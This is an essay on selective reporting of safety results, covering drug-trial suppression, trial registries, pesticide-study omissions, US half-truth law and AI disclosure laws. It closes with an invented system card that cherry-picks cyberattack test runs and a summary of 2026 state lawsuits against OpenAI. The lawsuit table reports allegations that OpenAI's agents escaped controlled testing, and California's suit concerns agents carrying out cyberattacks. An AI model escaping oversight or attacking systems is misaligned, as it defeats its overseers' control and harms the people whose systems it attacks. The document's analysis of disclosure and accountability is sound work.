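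### How much of the blame belongs to journals

Drug companies can object that they do not control what journals accept. Editors and reviewers may prefer striking results, and researchers may not write up a negative result that they expect a journal to reject. Turner and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the bias came from companies and authors not submitting articles and how much came from journals rejecting them.

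Journals' preferences may well explain why some of the 23 trials are missing, particularly the older ones, when a company had few other ways to reach doctors. But a company can now put results on its own website. *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) used a complete set of paroxetine trials that GSK had been required to post online. Journals' preferences also could not explain why Pfizer refused to give IQWiG a list. CBS News' *Pfizer Violated Own Rules to Hide Depression Drug Studies* reports that, in the same round of assessments, IQWiG praised GSK for providing its full set of studies on another antidepressant.

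Turner and colleagues respond to another possible defence, that some trials were too flawed to publish. They argue that well-funded companies had designed these trials to international standards and owed participants a public explanation for any trial they did not publish. More than a quarter of the patients, 3,449 people, were in trials whose results were never published.

Journals bear more of the responsibility for the 11 misreported trials, because editors accepted those articles and could have asked to see the original plans. But the authors chose which results to highlight, and they or the sponsor knew what the plans said. Some journals now offer to accept a study before anyone knows its results, which removes the journals' own reason to favour positive findings. According to the 2022 update, more than 300 journals had adopted this approach, but few of them were major medical journals.

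Pfizer responded to the German analysis by saying that it "discloses the results of its clinical trials to regulatory authorities all around the world", as quoted in Pharmafile's *Researchers unearth Pfizer's buried data*. Even if that is true, disclosure to regulators does not help a doctor who has access only to the journals. Companies had also given the FDA the results of all 74 trials in the 2008 study, but many of those results came out only through freedom of information requests.

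## Trial registries and the duty to notify every study

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA already had a list of them. A public trial registry gives everyone such a list, along with each trial's plan, so anyone can later check whether the results appeared and whether they match the plan.

A 1997 US law created such a registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000. At first the law covered only treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, noted that compliance was incomplete even where the law required registration. They cited the suppressed results on paroxetine and Vioxx as reasons for a complete public registry.

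### What the rules require

Medical journals required trial registration before most legislators did. Since 2005, member journals of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required researchers who want to publish a trial to register it before enrolling the first patient, according to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* The entry must include the trial's purpose, design, locations, criteria for taking part, and primary and secondary outcomes. But the rule does not require anyone to publish results.

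Congress added that duty in 2007, initially only for products the FDA had approved for at least one use. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the duty to trials of products the FDA has not approved, even if it never approves them. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that results are due on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. The law covers most trials of FDA-regulated products with a connection to the United States, but not the earliest safety trials in people or feasibility studies of medical devices.

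To enforce the duty, the FDA first sends a "pre-notice" asking the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to fix the problem, and may follow it with a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days after the formal notice faces fines of up to $10,000 a day. An FDA presentation also lists the loss of grant funding, court injunctions and criminal prosecution as possible penalties.

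The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect in January 2022, requires a summary of results within a year of a trial's end and lets member states set the penalties. The earlier rules had large gaps. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials with overdue results in October 2020. Only four clearly fell under the US reporting law, although a US court had recently extended that law to older trials. Neither European nor British law required the universities to post summary results for the rest.

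### Success rates before and after registration

If researchers had been choosing their outcomes after seeing the data, registration should have made successful trials rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for such a drop in 55 large heart disease trials that a US government institute had funded between 1970 and 2012. The drug or dietary supplement significantly improved the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

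Researchers registered all of the later trials before publishing them but none of the earlier ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several rival explanations. Tougher comparisons were not the cause, since about the same share of trials tested the treatment against a placebo (64% of the later trials and 60% of the earlier ones). Companies had contributed money or drugs to 92% of the later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely, if anything. Journals' preference for positive findings is also an unlikely cause, because researchers publish nearly all trials of this size. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more closely involved in running its trials. They could not rule out either explanation.

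Their list of trials suggests another possibility, since many of the earlier trials judged a treatment by a physical measurement, such as blood pressure or artery width. Such measurements are often easier to improve than the number of deaths or heart attacks. The table roughly sorts the trials by primary outcome.

| Primary outcome | Trials showing a benefit, published before 2000 | Trials showing a benefit, published in 2000 or later |
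|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks and other clinical events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Blood pressure, artery width and other measurements | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The later trials measured clinical events more often, but success also became much rarer among trials that measured such events, so the change in what was measured explains little of the drop in success.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one, which is the best evidence that registration mattered. If the researchers had been free to present those outcomes as primary, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate. But this shows only what researchers could have done. Finding out whether the earlier researchers did switch outcomes would require comparing their articles with their original plans.

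Many researchers must also have registered their trials partway through, because funding for 18 of the 25 trials began before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Registering then still prevents switching if nobody has seen the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols.

Kaplan and Irvin caution that their study cannot show that registration caused the drop. Trials with outcomes fixed in advance usually succeed more than 8% of the time. The FDA judged about half of the antidepressant trials positive, even though companies had specified the outcomes beforehand. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably contributed to the drop in the heart trials' success rate, but by an unknown amount.

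### Checking articles against the plans

A registered outcome prevents switching only if someone compares it with the article. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading journals were doing this by checking all 67 trials the journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared each article with a protocol written before the trial began or, if they could not find one, with the registry entry from that time. They counted changes that the article disclosed as correct reporting. When they found an undisclosed change, they sent the journal a letter for publication.

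| Journal | Trials checked | Trials with undisclosed discrepancies | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The total of 58 trials (87%) may overstate the problem, because a single missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count, and the average trial had planned 12. More seriously, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome. The articles also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new.

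Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better, so their counts measure undisclosed switching rather than cherry-picking. They cite a review of earlier research, which found that switching favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials where this was checked.

Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that readers could compare the documents for themselves. Each comparison took the researchers between one and seven hours, which is a lot to ask of a doctor. This journal and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* also said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, even though their articles included 116 outcomes that nobody had declared.

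The *Annals* editors objected that plans can be wrong and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". Researchers do sometimes need to change a plan, but COMPare asked only that they disclose the change. The editors' stronger objection was that registry entries could be vague or out of date. For one trial, the COMPare team itself found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so a reader could not tell which set was the plan.

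### Missing results and unused fines

US law requires the results of certain clinical trials to be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, regardless of what journal editors require. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that of 4,209 trials whose results were due, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. In April 2026, the FDA announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered by the law had no results on the site. The share without results may therefore have fallen from 36% to about 30%, but the two analyses may have identified covered trials differently.

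On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". The FDA's figures do not establish this, because they show only how many results are missing, not whether they were unfavourable.

Universities also fail to post many trial results, although they usually have less to gain from favourable ones. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, not all of which the law covered. Only 46% had summary results in the registry, but 81% had reported results somewhere within five years, such as in an article or on a conference poster. Some of the gaps in the registry are therefore due to neglect or to publication elsewhere.

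The FDA rarely goes beyond a reminder. By April 2026 it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 (Wicks and Clissold, 2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). It had never collected a fine (TechTarget, *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*). In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

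The formal notices seem to work. In 2022 the FDA sent one to Ocugen, whose eye drug had failed on its primary outcomes, and the company posted the results within 30 days. The campaign group UAEM calls the notices highly successful but criticises the FDA for sending so few. Because notices are rare, and a sponsor who receives one can still avoid the daily fines by complying within 30 days, most sponsors who miss the deadline have little reason to hurry.

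### Pesticide studies missing from European files

Even a regulator may not know which studies a company has run. The EU's pesticide reviews rely largely on toxicity studies that manufacturers commission. Mie and Rudén (2022), in *What you don’t know can still hurt you*, reported that applicants for renewed approval of the weedkiller glyphosate had not submitted a 2001 study in which a related form of the chemical affected the activity of young rats.

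The researchers then looked for other missing studies. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* (2023), they identified 35 studies of harm to the developing brain that companies had given to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Nine (26%) were missing from the most recent European application for the same pesticide, and the researchers found no justification for leaving them out.

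Three of the nine studies influenced European decisions once regulators considered them, and another four could do so. For example, Syngenta sponsored studies of the insecticide abamectin in 2005 and 2007, but European regulators did not have them until Austria asked for them between 2016 and 2018. The EU then lowered its safe exposure limits, which meant restricting or ending some uses, such as on apples.

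European regulators had already seen at least one of the nine studies missing from the latest applications. They had evaluated Bayer's study of the pesticide ethoprophos in 2005, before a different company left it out of its 2016 application. In several cases, the applicant was not the company that had paid for the study, so Mie and Rudén could not tell which company was responsible for the omission.

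Mie and Rudén also did not compare the results of the missing studies with those of the 26 that companies had submitted, so they showed that the European files were incomplete, but not that companies left studies out because of their results. However, their method could not find any study that a company had kept from both regulators.

Bayer and Syngenta, which had each sponsored three of the missing studies, said they had complied with all regulatory requirements, according to *Firms withheld pesticide toxicity data from EU* (2023). At a European Parliament hearing in July 2023, they said they had provided all "relevant" studies, according to a Guardian report reposted by Vietnam Agriculture. Chemistry World's *Finding the line between commercially sensitive information and public and environmental protection* reports that the European Commission considered the omissions a breach of the companies'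 legal obligations.

The dispute depends on who decides which studies are relevant. European law did not require a brain-development study for every pesticide, but it did require "a full and unbiased report of the studies conducted", or a justification for leaving information out. The Commission has the stronger case on that wording, because if a company could leave out any study it considered irrelevant without saying so, it would not have to justify the omission.

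### Notifying a study before it starts

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019) closed much of this gap for new studies. Since March 27, 2021, a company that commissions a study to support an application must notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) before the study starts. The duty covers pesticides as well as products such as new foods and food additives. The company must name the study and the laboratory and give the planned dates, and laboratories in the EU must send their own notifications.

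An application is invalid if it includes a study that the company failed to notify in time, or leaves out one that it did notify, unless the company has a valid reason. A company that wants to run three studies and submit only the best does not yet know which that will be. To be sure it can use the best one, it has to notify all three, and it must then submit all three. A company whose application fails can apply again, but regulators wait six months before assessing the new application.

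Early figures show that EFSA applied the rule strictly. By June 2023 it had ended 10 of 19 new applications for novel foods at the first check, all because of problems with study notification, according to a guest article in NutraIngredients (2023). Meat-Milk's *EFSA a respins un mare numar de cereri de autorizatii* reports that six applications contained studies notified too late, three contained studies that the company had not notified, and the tenth had several faults, including a notified study that was missing from the application.

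Most of these companies seem to have made procedural mistakes, and the figures do not show that any of them hid a bad result. EFSA received all ten applications by July 2022, when the rule was still new. National authorities, rather than EFSA, must check applications for health claims on food, according to EFSA's *MS role in managing applications for regulated products* (2026), so regulators may differ in how strictly they apply the rule.

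The rule does not cover studies that began before March 2021, which will remain the main evidence on pesticides for years. Mie and Rudén found that only four of the EU's 318 approved active substances, excluding microorganisms and substances considered low-risk, had first been approved in the previous five years. Companies rarely repeat old studies when they seek to renew an approval.

A company could also run an unannounced pilot study outside the EU and then notify a formal study only if the pilot's result was encouraging. It could not use the pilot in its application, but it would already have a good idea of how the formal study would turn out.

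### What makes the duty enforceable

A registration date is useful only if it comes before the results and later edits remain visible. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of its entries, so the COMPare researchers could find the outcomes planned before a trial began, even if someone later changed them.

The duty must also apply to something regulators can identify and count. A clinical trial has patients and hospitals, and a toxicity study usually has a laboratory, a start date and a final report. Small, cheap tests are harder to track. Mie and Rudén point out that companies are more likely to repeat such tests, perhaps with a slightly different design, and can then submit only some of the results. Many tests of AI models are even easier to repeat, which makes it harder to define what a developer would have to register.

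A registry alone cannot reveal a study that nobody entered. Mie and Rudén could find the missing pesticide studies only because the EPA had its own files. They suggest that European authorities also use the lists of studies that inspectors can obtain from testing laboratories, which might reveal studies that companies did not give to any regulator. Notifications from laboratories now provide a similar check on new studies in the EU.

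The penalty should follow automatically when a company breaks the rule. FDA officials have to pursue each sponsor separately, and the threat of $10,000 a day means little if they rarely do. European regulators have a simpler penalty, because they can refuse a company's application. But that does not affect a company that never applies, and it does nothing about the older pesticide studies. Mie and Rudén knew of no company that had been penalized in the EU for withholding such a study, beyond having to hand it over. In the United States, by contrast, GSK pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to give the FDA certain safety data on its diabetes drug Avandia and accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million.

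## When leaving something out is unlawful: the half-truth rule

GSK paid a fine over Avandia because a specific American law required it to give the FDA its safety data. No general law requires a company to tell the public about its bad results. But a company that chooses to speak must not mislead people by leaving things out, and some selective reporting breaks that rule.

### The common-law rule on partial disclosure

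Under American contract law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as fraud), people generally have no duty to disclose what they know, but someone who shares part of it must add more if that part would mislead on its own (Azmat, 2025, *Doing Things With Half-Truths*). According to the law review article *Half-Truths*, the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats a true statement as fraudulent if the speaker "knows or believes" that it is materially misleading because of what it omits. Under this rule, a speaker who doesn't realize that an omission makes a statement misleading does not commit fraud.

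Many of the classic cases are about property. In *Kraft v. Lowe*, a seller told a buyer that the plumbing was all right. The plumbing worked, but he knew it drained into a septic tank, and the owner would eventually have to pay a substantial sum to connect it to the public sewer. In *Kannavos v. Annino* (1969), the seller had advertised houses as rented to several households without mentioning that zoning rules forbade this. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court wrote that half-truths "may be as actionable as whole lies".

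A person who was misled can sue only if they did not know the missing fact, relied on the statement, and lost something as a result. *Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, a chapter in a legal handbook, lists other situations that create a duty to speak, such as learning something new that makes an earlier statement false or misleading. A developer could face that duty if it published a reassuring system card and its model then failed a new test.

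### Silence in securities law

Investors who sue over misleading statements usually rely on Rule 10b-5(b), issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule bans untrue statements of material fact, and it bans leaving out a material fact needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court cited the words "statements made" in holding that an omission violates the rule only if it makes something the company said misleading.

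Macquarie owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining, and its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had broken a separate SEC rule requiring companies to report known trends likely to affect their income.

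The Court unanimously held that breaking the separate rule was not enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b). Investors must point to something the company said that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who ate a whole cake. He tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert, but not if he says nothing about it.

Moab had also argued that investors know companies must report bad trends, and so take silence to mean there are none. This resembles the economists' argument that buyers should draw conclusions from silence. The Court replied that accepting Moab's argument would make the words "statements made" meaningless and turn a rule against fraud into a general duty to disclose. It added that the SEC can still punish companies that break its disclosure rules. Congress had also explicitly banned some pure omissions in Section 11 of the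 Securities Act, which covers registration statements, the documents companies file before selling securities to the public.

The Court did not decide when a true statement is misleading enough to count as a half-truth. A federal appeals court considered that question in January 2026, according to *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026). The appeals court upheld the dismissal of investors' claims against the financial company Alliance Data because the company's statements and the facts it left out were at different "levels of generality".

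Critics think this approach is too lenient on companies. Azmat calls the securities version of the half-truth rule formalistic and mechanical compared with the common law. Langevoort (2025) worries that the presumption in favour of silence helps public companies conceal "troubling truths and risks", and argues that it needs robust limits. But without a presumption of this kind, investors could sue over almost any undisclosed fact that later turned out to matter. The Court's reading also fits the rule's wording better than Moab's did.

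### Opinions about safety

Many claims in system cards are opinions, such as the belief that a model is safe enough to release. In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court explained when an opinion can mislead. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued under Section 11.

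The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But readers may reasonably make assumptions about how the company formed that opinion. If a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, it could mislead investors even though it believes what it wrote. The funds alleged that one of Omnicare's own lawyers had warned that a contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare's omissions were misleading.

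A company that states an opinion does not have to mention every fact that weighs against that opinion. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* stresses that investors know opinions involve weighing competing facts, and that courts must consider any warnings elsewhere in the document.

### Bad results that are not statistically significant

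In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), the drug company Matrixx argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that it could ignore reports of harm until they were numerous enough to be statistically significant. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that allegedly made up about 70% of its sales. According to the investors who sued, a doctor had told the company in 1999 that some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it, and another doctor had seen ten such patients by September 2003. In November 2003 Matrixx warned investors that product liability claims could hurt its business, but it did not mention that two people had already sued over their loss of smell.

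The Court unanimously rejected Matrixx's proposed rule because it would exclude information that a reasonable investor would consider significant, as Pink Sheet reported. The Court let the lawsuit continue without deciding whether Zicam caused the harm. According to Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Bright Line Test for Materiality*, the Court gave particular weight to a press release suggesting that studies had cleared Zicam, although Matrixx had conducted none on loss of smell.

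An AI developer therefore can't assume it may omit a worrying uplift result just because it was not statistically significant, especially if the developer also claims its tests found no uplift. But the decision does not require companies to publish every complaint. *The Materiality Standard After Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* concludes that reports of side effects will generally not be material on their own.

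### Misleading consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, can act on behalf of customers who choose a model because of its safety record, even if they own no shares in the developer. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), as summarised by the FTC (2016), an omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably. The FTC can sometimes presume that an omission will give consumers false beliefs, but in other cases it needs evidence.

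This test is easier to meet than the test for securities fraud because it does not require intent. Fair (2019), in an outline of advertising law, adds that the FTC does not have to prove that anyone was injured before asking a court to stop the practice. But the FTC's ban covers only commercial speech, and a developer could argue that its system card is a scientific report. That argument would be weaker if the developer published the card at a product launch and quoted it in sales material.

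### California's and New York's AI laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans certain misleading statements about AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as it stood just before the legislature passed it. Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

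California's ban covers much more because it includes the word "misleading". According to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against knowingly making "any false statement" did not cover statements that were misleading but not false. If California had banned only false statements, a developer accused of a half-truth could have used the same defence.

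SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A misleading claim about how a chatbot responds to users who mention self-harm would probably fall outside the ban, although the FTC could still pursue it.

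A developer has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Good faith alone would excuse many misleading statements, since people who mislead others with true statements often consider themselves honest. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators reduced from $10 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, so customers and investors have to sue under other laws.

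New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). They will also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The act bans materially false or misleading statements in these reports.

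The table compares the main laws that could apply to a misleading system card.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Whether silence alone is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | The person misled | The speaker knew or believed the statement was misleading, and the victim relied on it and suffered a loss | Only if something else creates a duty to speak |
| Rule 10b-5(b) | Investors who bought or sold the securities, or the SEC | A material omission made a statement misleading, and the company had a culpable state of mind; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | No |
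| Section 11 | Investors who bought the securities | The registration statement contained a material error or omission; they need not prove intent | Yes, if the law required the company to state the fact |
| FTC Act | The FTC | The omission was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Only if the silence itself is misleading |
| SB 53's ban on misleading statements | California's attorney general | The statement was materially misleading and the good-faith exception does not apply | No, but SB 53 separately requires developers to publish some results |

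### Three sentences from an invented system card

Suppose a developer tests a new model for two catastrophic risks. The model refuses 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. The developer runs a simulated cyberattack test five times, and the model succeeds in 4%, 13%, 15%, 18% and 20% of attempts, an average of 14%. The developer's safety policy treats a success rate above 10% as a serious risk.

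In one version of the card, the developer writes that "the model refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons" and never mentions cyberattacks. Investors would probably lose a case under Rule 10b-5(b), because a sentence about biological weapons implies nothing about cyberattacks. Their case would be strongest if the sentence appeared under a heading such as "Results of our catastrophic-risk tests", because readers might then assume that the list was complete. The developer could reply that every card is selective and that the heading does not promise a complete list. California's attorney general might have an easier case, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

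Suppose the developer instead writes, "We tested extensively and found no serious risk." This is much harder to defend because it is a claim about all the testing. The average result was above the developer's own limit, so a court might find the sentence simply false. The developer could argue that "serious" is a matter of opinion, and that it sincerely expected its safeguards to block real attacks. *Omnicare* would protect that opinion if the only problem were an isolated fact against it. But a reader of "we tested extensively" expects the conclusion to fit the test results, and a model that exceeds the developer's limit is more than an isolated fact. The developer would have a better defence if the model had narrowly failed one of fifty minor tests, or if the card had explained the failure on the next page.

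In a third version, the developer writes, "The result of our cyberattack test was 4%." One run did produce that number, but "the result" implies that it was the only run or that 4% was typical. The other four runs were all above the limit. The developer could not argue that the statement and the omission were at different levels of generality, because both concern the same test. If the other runs had scored between 3% and 5%, omitting them would have been careless but probably not material.

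The developer might say that it discarded the four higher scores because of a software fault. That would be a good defence if the fault was real and the developer would have discarded a low score for the same reason, but not if nobody had looked for a fault until the model failed. Labelling the figure "lowest of five runs" would have removed the false impression that it was the only result, though readers would still not know that the average was above the limit.

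A lawsuit over a clearly misleading sentence can still fail. A customer suing for fraud would have to show that they relied on the card, and an investor would have to show that the omission affected the share price or their decision to buy. In California, the developer could dispute whether success in a simulation is relevant to attacks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

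### How compliance reports and stock-market listings increase the risk

The new state laws require developers to create records that could help prove that a system card left out a bad result. Pao and colleagues illustrate this with a lawsuit about driverless cars. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. It had to give regulators a fuller account, which became public only after California suspended its permit. When investors sued, the court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record. In March 2025, it allowed key claims to proceed.

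A developer's confidential risk summaries could be used in the same way if they contradicted its system card. Outsiders can't get them by request, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. Investors can demand documents in a lawsuit, but usually only after a judge has refused to dismiss the case.

This timing is a problem for investors. In *2 AI Washing Rulings Apply Familiar Securities Fraud Rules*, Bongiorno, Lewis and colleagues review two cases in which investors accused a company of exaggerating its AI, known as "AI washing". They conclude that courts in early 2026 were applying the same rules as in other securities cases. Investors could proceed only if they identified specific, verifiable statements and described internal facts that contradicted those statements when they were made. Investors therefore need some inside information before they can use the courts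 to get more, and may have to depend on leaks, whistleblowers or a regulator's findings.

A developer faces more legal risk once it lists on a stock market. It can be liable under Section 11 for the registration statement it files to sell shares to the public, and investors don't have to prove intent. It must then publish regular reports on its business, which give investors more statements to compare with its safety records. Investors' losses are also easier to measure when the share price falls after bad news. Alphabet and Meta are already listed. Rule 10b-5 applies to private companies' securities too, but those companies usually have far fewer investors who could sue.

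There have been few such cases so far. Pao and colleagues cite a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, up 7% from 2024 and 129% from 2023, which implies about 15 cases in 2024 and seven in 2023. The state lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements and the FTC's inquiry could matter more because government agencies have investigative powers that investors lack.

### Whether liability makes companies say less

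The most serious objection to punishing half-truths is that companies may respond by publishing less. The Supreme Court acknowledged in *Matrixx* that companies can limit what they have to disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". They can also make vaguer statements. Pao and colleagues, partners at a law firm that represents companies, advise them to use plain, nontechnical language in public and to check for words such as "all" and "every". Pao and colleagues also note that courts often treat general claims about safety as mere promotion. A developer may therefore take less legal risk by writing "we take safety seriously" than by publishing a test score and the limit it was meant to stay below.

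Economic theory gives some reason to expect that banning half-truths would lead companies to disclose more. *On the Disclosure of Half-Truths and the Duty to Update* (2022) models a manager who chooses what to tell investors. In the model, when the law bans half-truths, the manager discloses a wider range of information, and investors become more suspicious of silence.

An example shows how a ban could have this effect, and how legal costs could undo it. Suppose buyers will pay $100 for a model that passes two safety tests, $50 for one that passes one, and nothing for one that fails both. A model is equally likely to pass or fail each test, and half of all developers have no results. A developer with one pass and one failure would like to publish only the pass. If the law forbids that, the developer does better by publishing both results and getting $50 than by staying silent and getting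 $40, which is what the silent developers' models are worth on average.

Now suppose that publishing any results also brings an average of $15 in legal costs, even for honest developers. The developer with one pass and one failure would net only $35 by publishing. If developers in that position stay silent, buyers will pay about $43 for a silent developer's model, so silence is the better choice. The effect of a ban therefore depends heavily on how much legal risk it creates for honest developers. SB 53's good-faith exception reduces that risk for careful developers. The law also requires large developers to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk results, so they cannot lawfully stay completely silent.

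## The 2026 lawsuits over OpenAI's safety statements

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of deceiving people about the safety of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a state consumer law that, like the FTC's test, does not require proof of intent to deceive. But to collect civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, Florida must show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

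On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated their suits, share the same lawyers and used long identical passages. The complaints are therefore closer to one set of accusations than to eight independent investigations. Texas has filed a similar suit accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable without giving it adequate guardrails, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

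California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its autonomous agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes this as the first state suit over the agents' cyberattacks, though in October Iowa's suit had already included a claim about OpenAI's testing of agents. Oregon sued the next day for at least $2 billion, mainly over harm to children, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

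The FTC also opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. By October 15 it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency is seeking documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials.

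The claims in all of these suits are allegations, and no court has yet decided whether they are true.

### What OpenAI said and what the plaintiffs say it knew

The table lists the main allegations. The last is from California, and the others are from Florida and, in part, the states that sued in October.

| What OpenAI told the public | What the plaintiffs say it knew | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
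| Safety is "core to our mission" | ChatGPT often gave false or dangerous information | A false statement |
| ChatGPT can help people manage their health or run a business | It makes mistakes, which the advertisements did not mention | A false statement and a misleading omission |
| ChatGPT is safe for teenagers | It could encourage self-harm, violence and dependence | A false statement and a misleading omission |
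| A new safety team would get 20% of OpenAI's computing power | The team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest equipment | A broken promise |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI evaluated its GPT-4o model for only one week | A false statement and unsafe conduct |
| OpenAI tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight | Its agents had escaped, and it ignored or missed the signs | A false statement and unsafe conduct |

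The statement about OpenAI's mission is probably the hardest to challenge, because it is so general. The promise of computing power is easier to check, since it contains a number and OpenAI's own records would show whether the company kept it. OpenAI could still reply that it intended to keep the promise when it made it.

The Florida Attorney General cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew of the dangers. In it, OpenAI warned that the model might produce harmful content, "such as giving advice on committing crimes". The warning is good evidence of what OpenAI knew, but it also shows that the company had published the risk, so the dispute is about who saw the warning. Few parents who see an advertisement for ChatGPT will have read a technical report, just as few doctors who read about Celebrex in a journal had seen the FDA's files.

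Florida says it has personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but makes its other allegations on "information and belief". Much of its account of what OpenAI knew comes from news articles and former employees rather than internal documents. Critics of Study 329 had much stronger evidence from the drug company's drafts and memos.

### GPT-4o's week of testing

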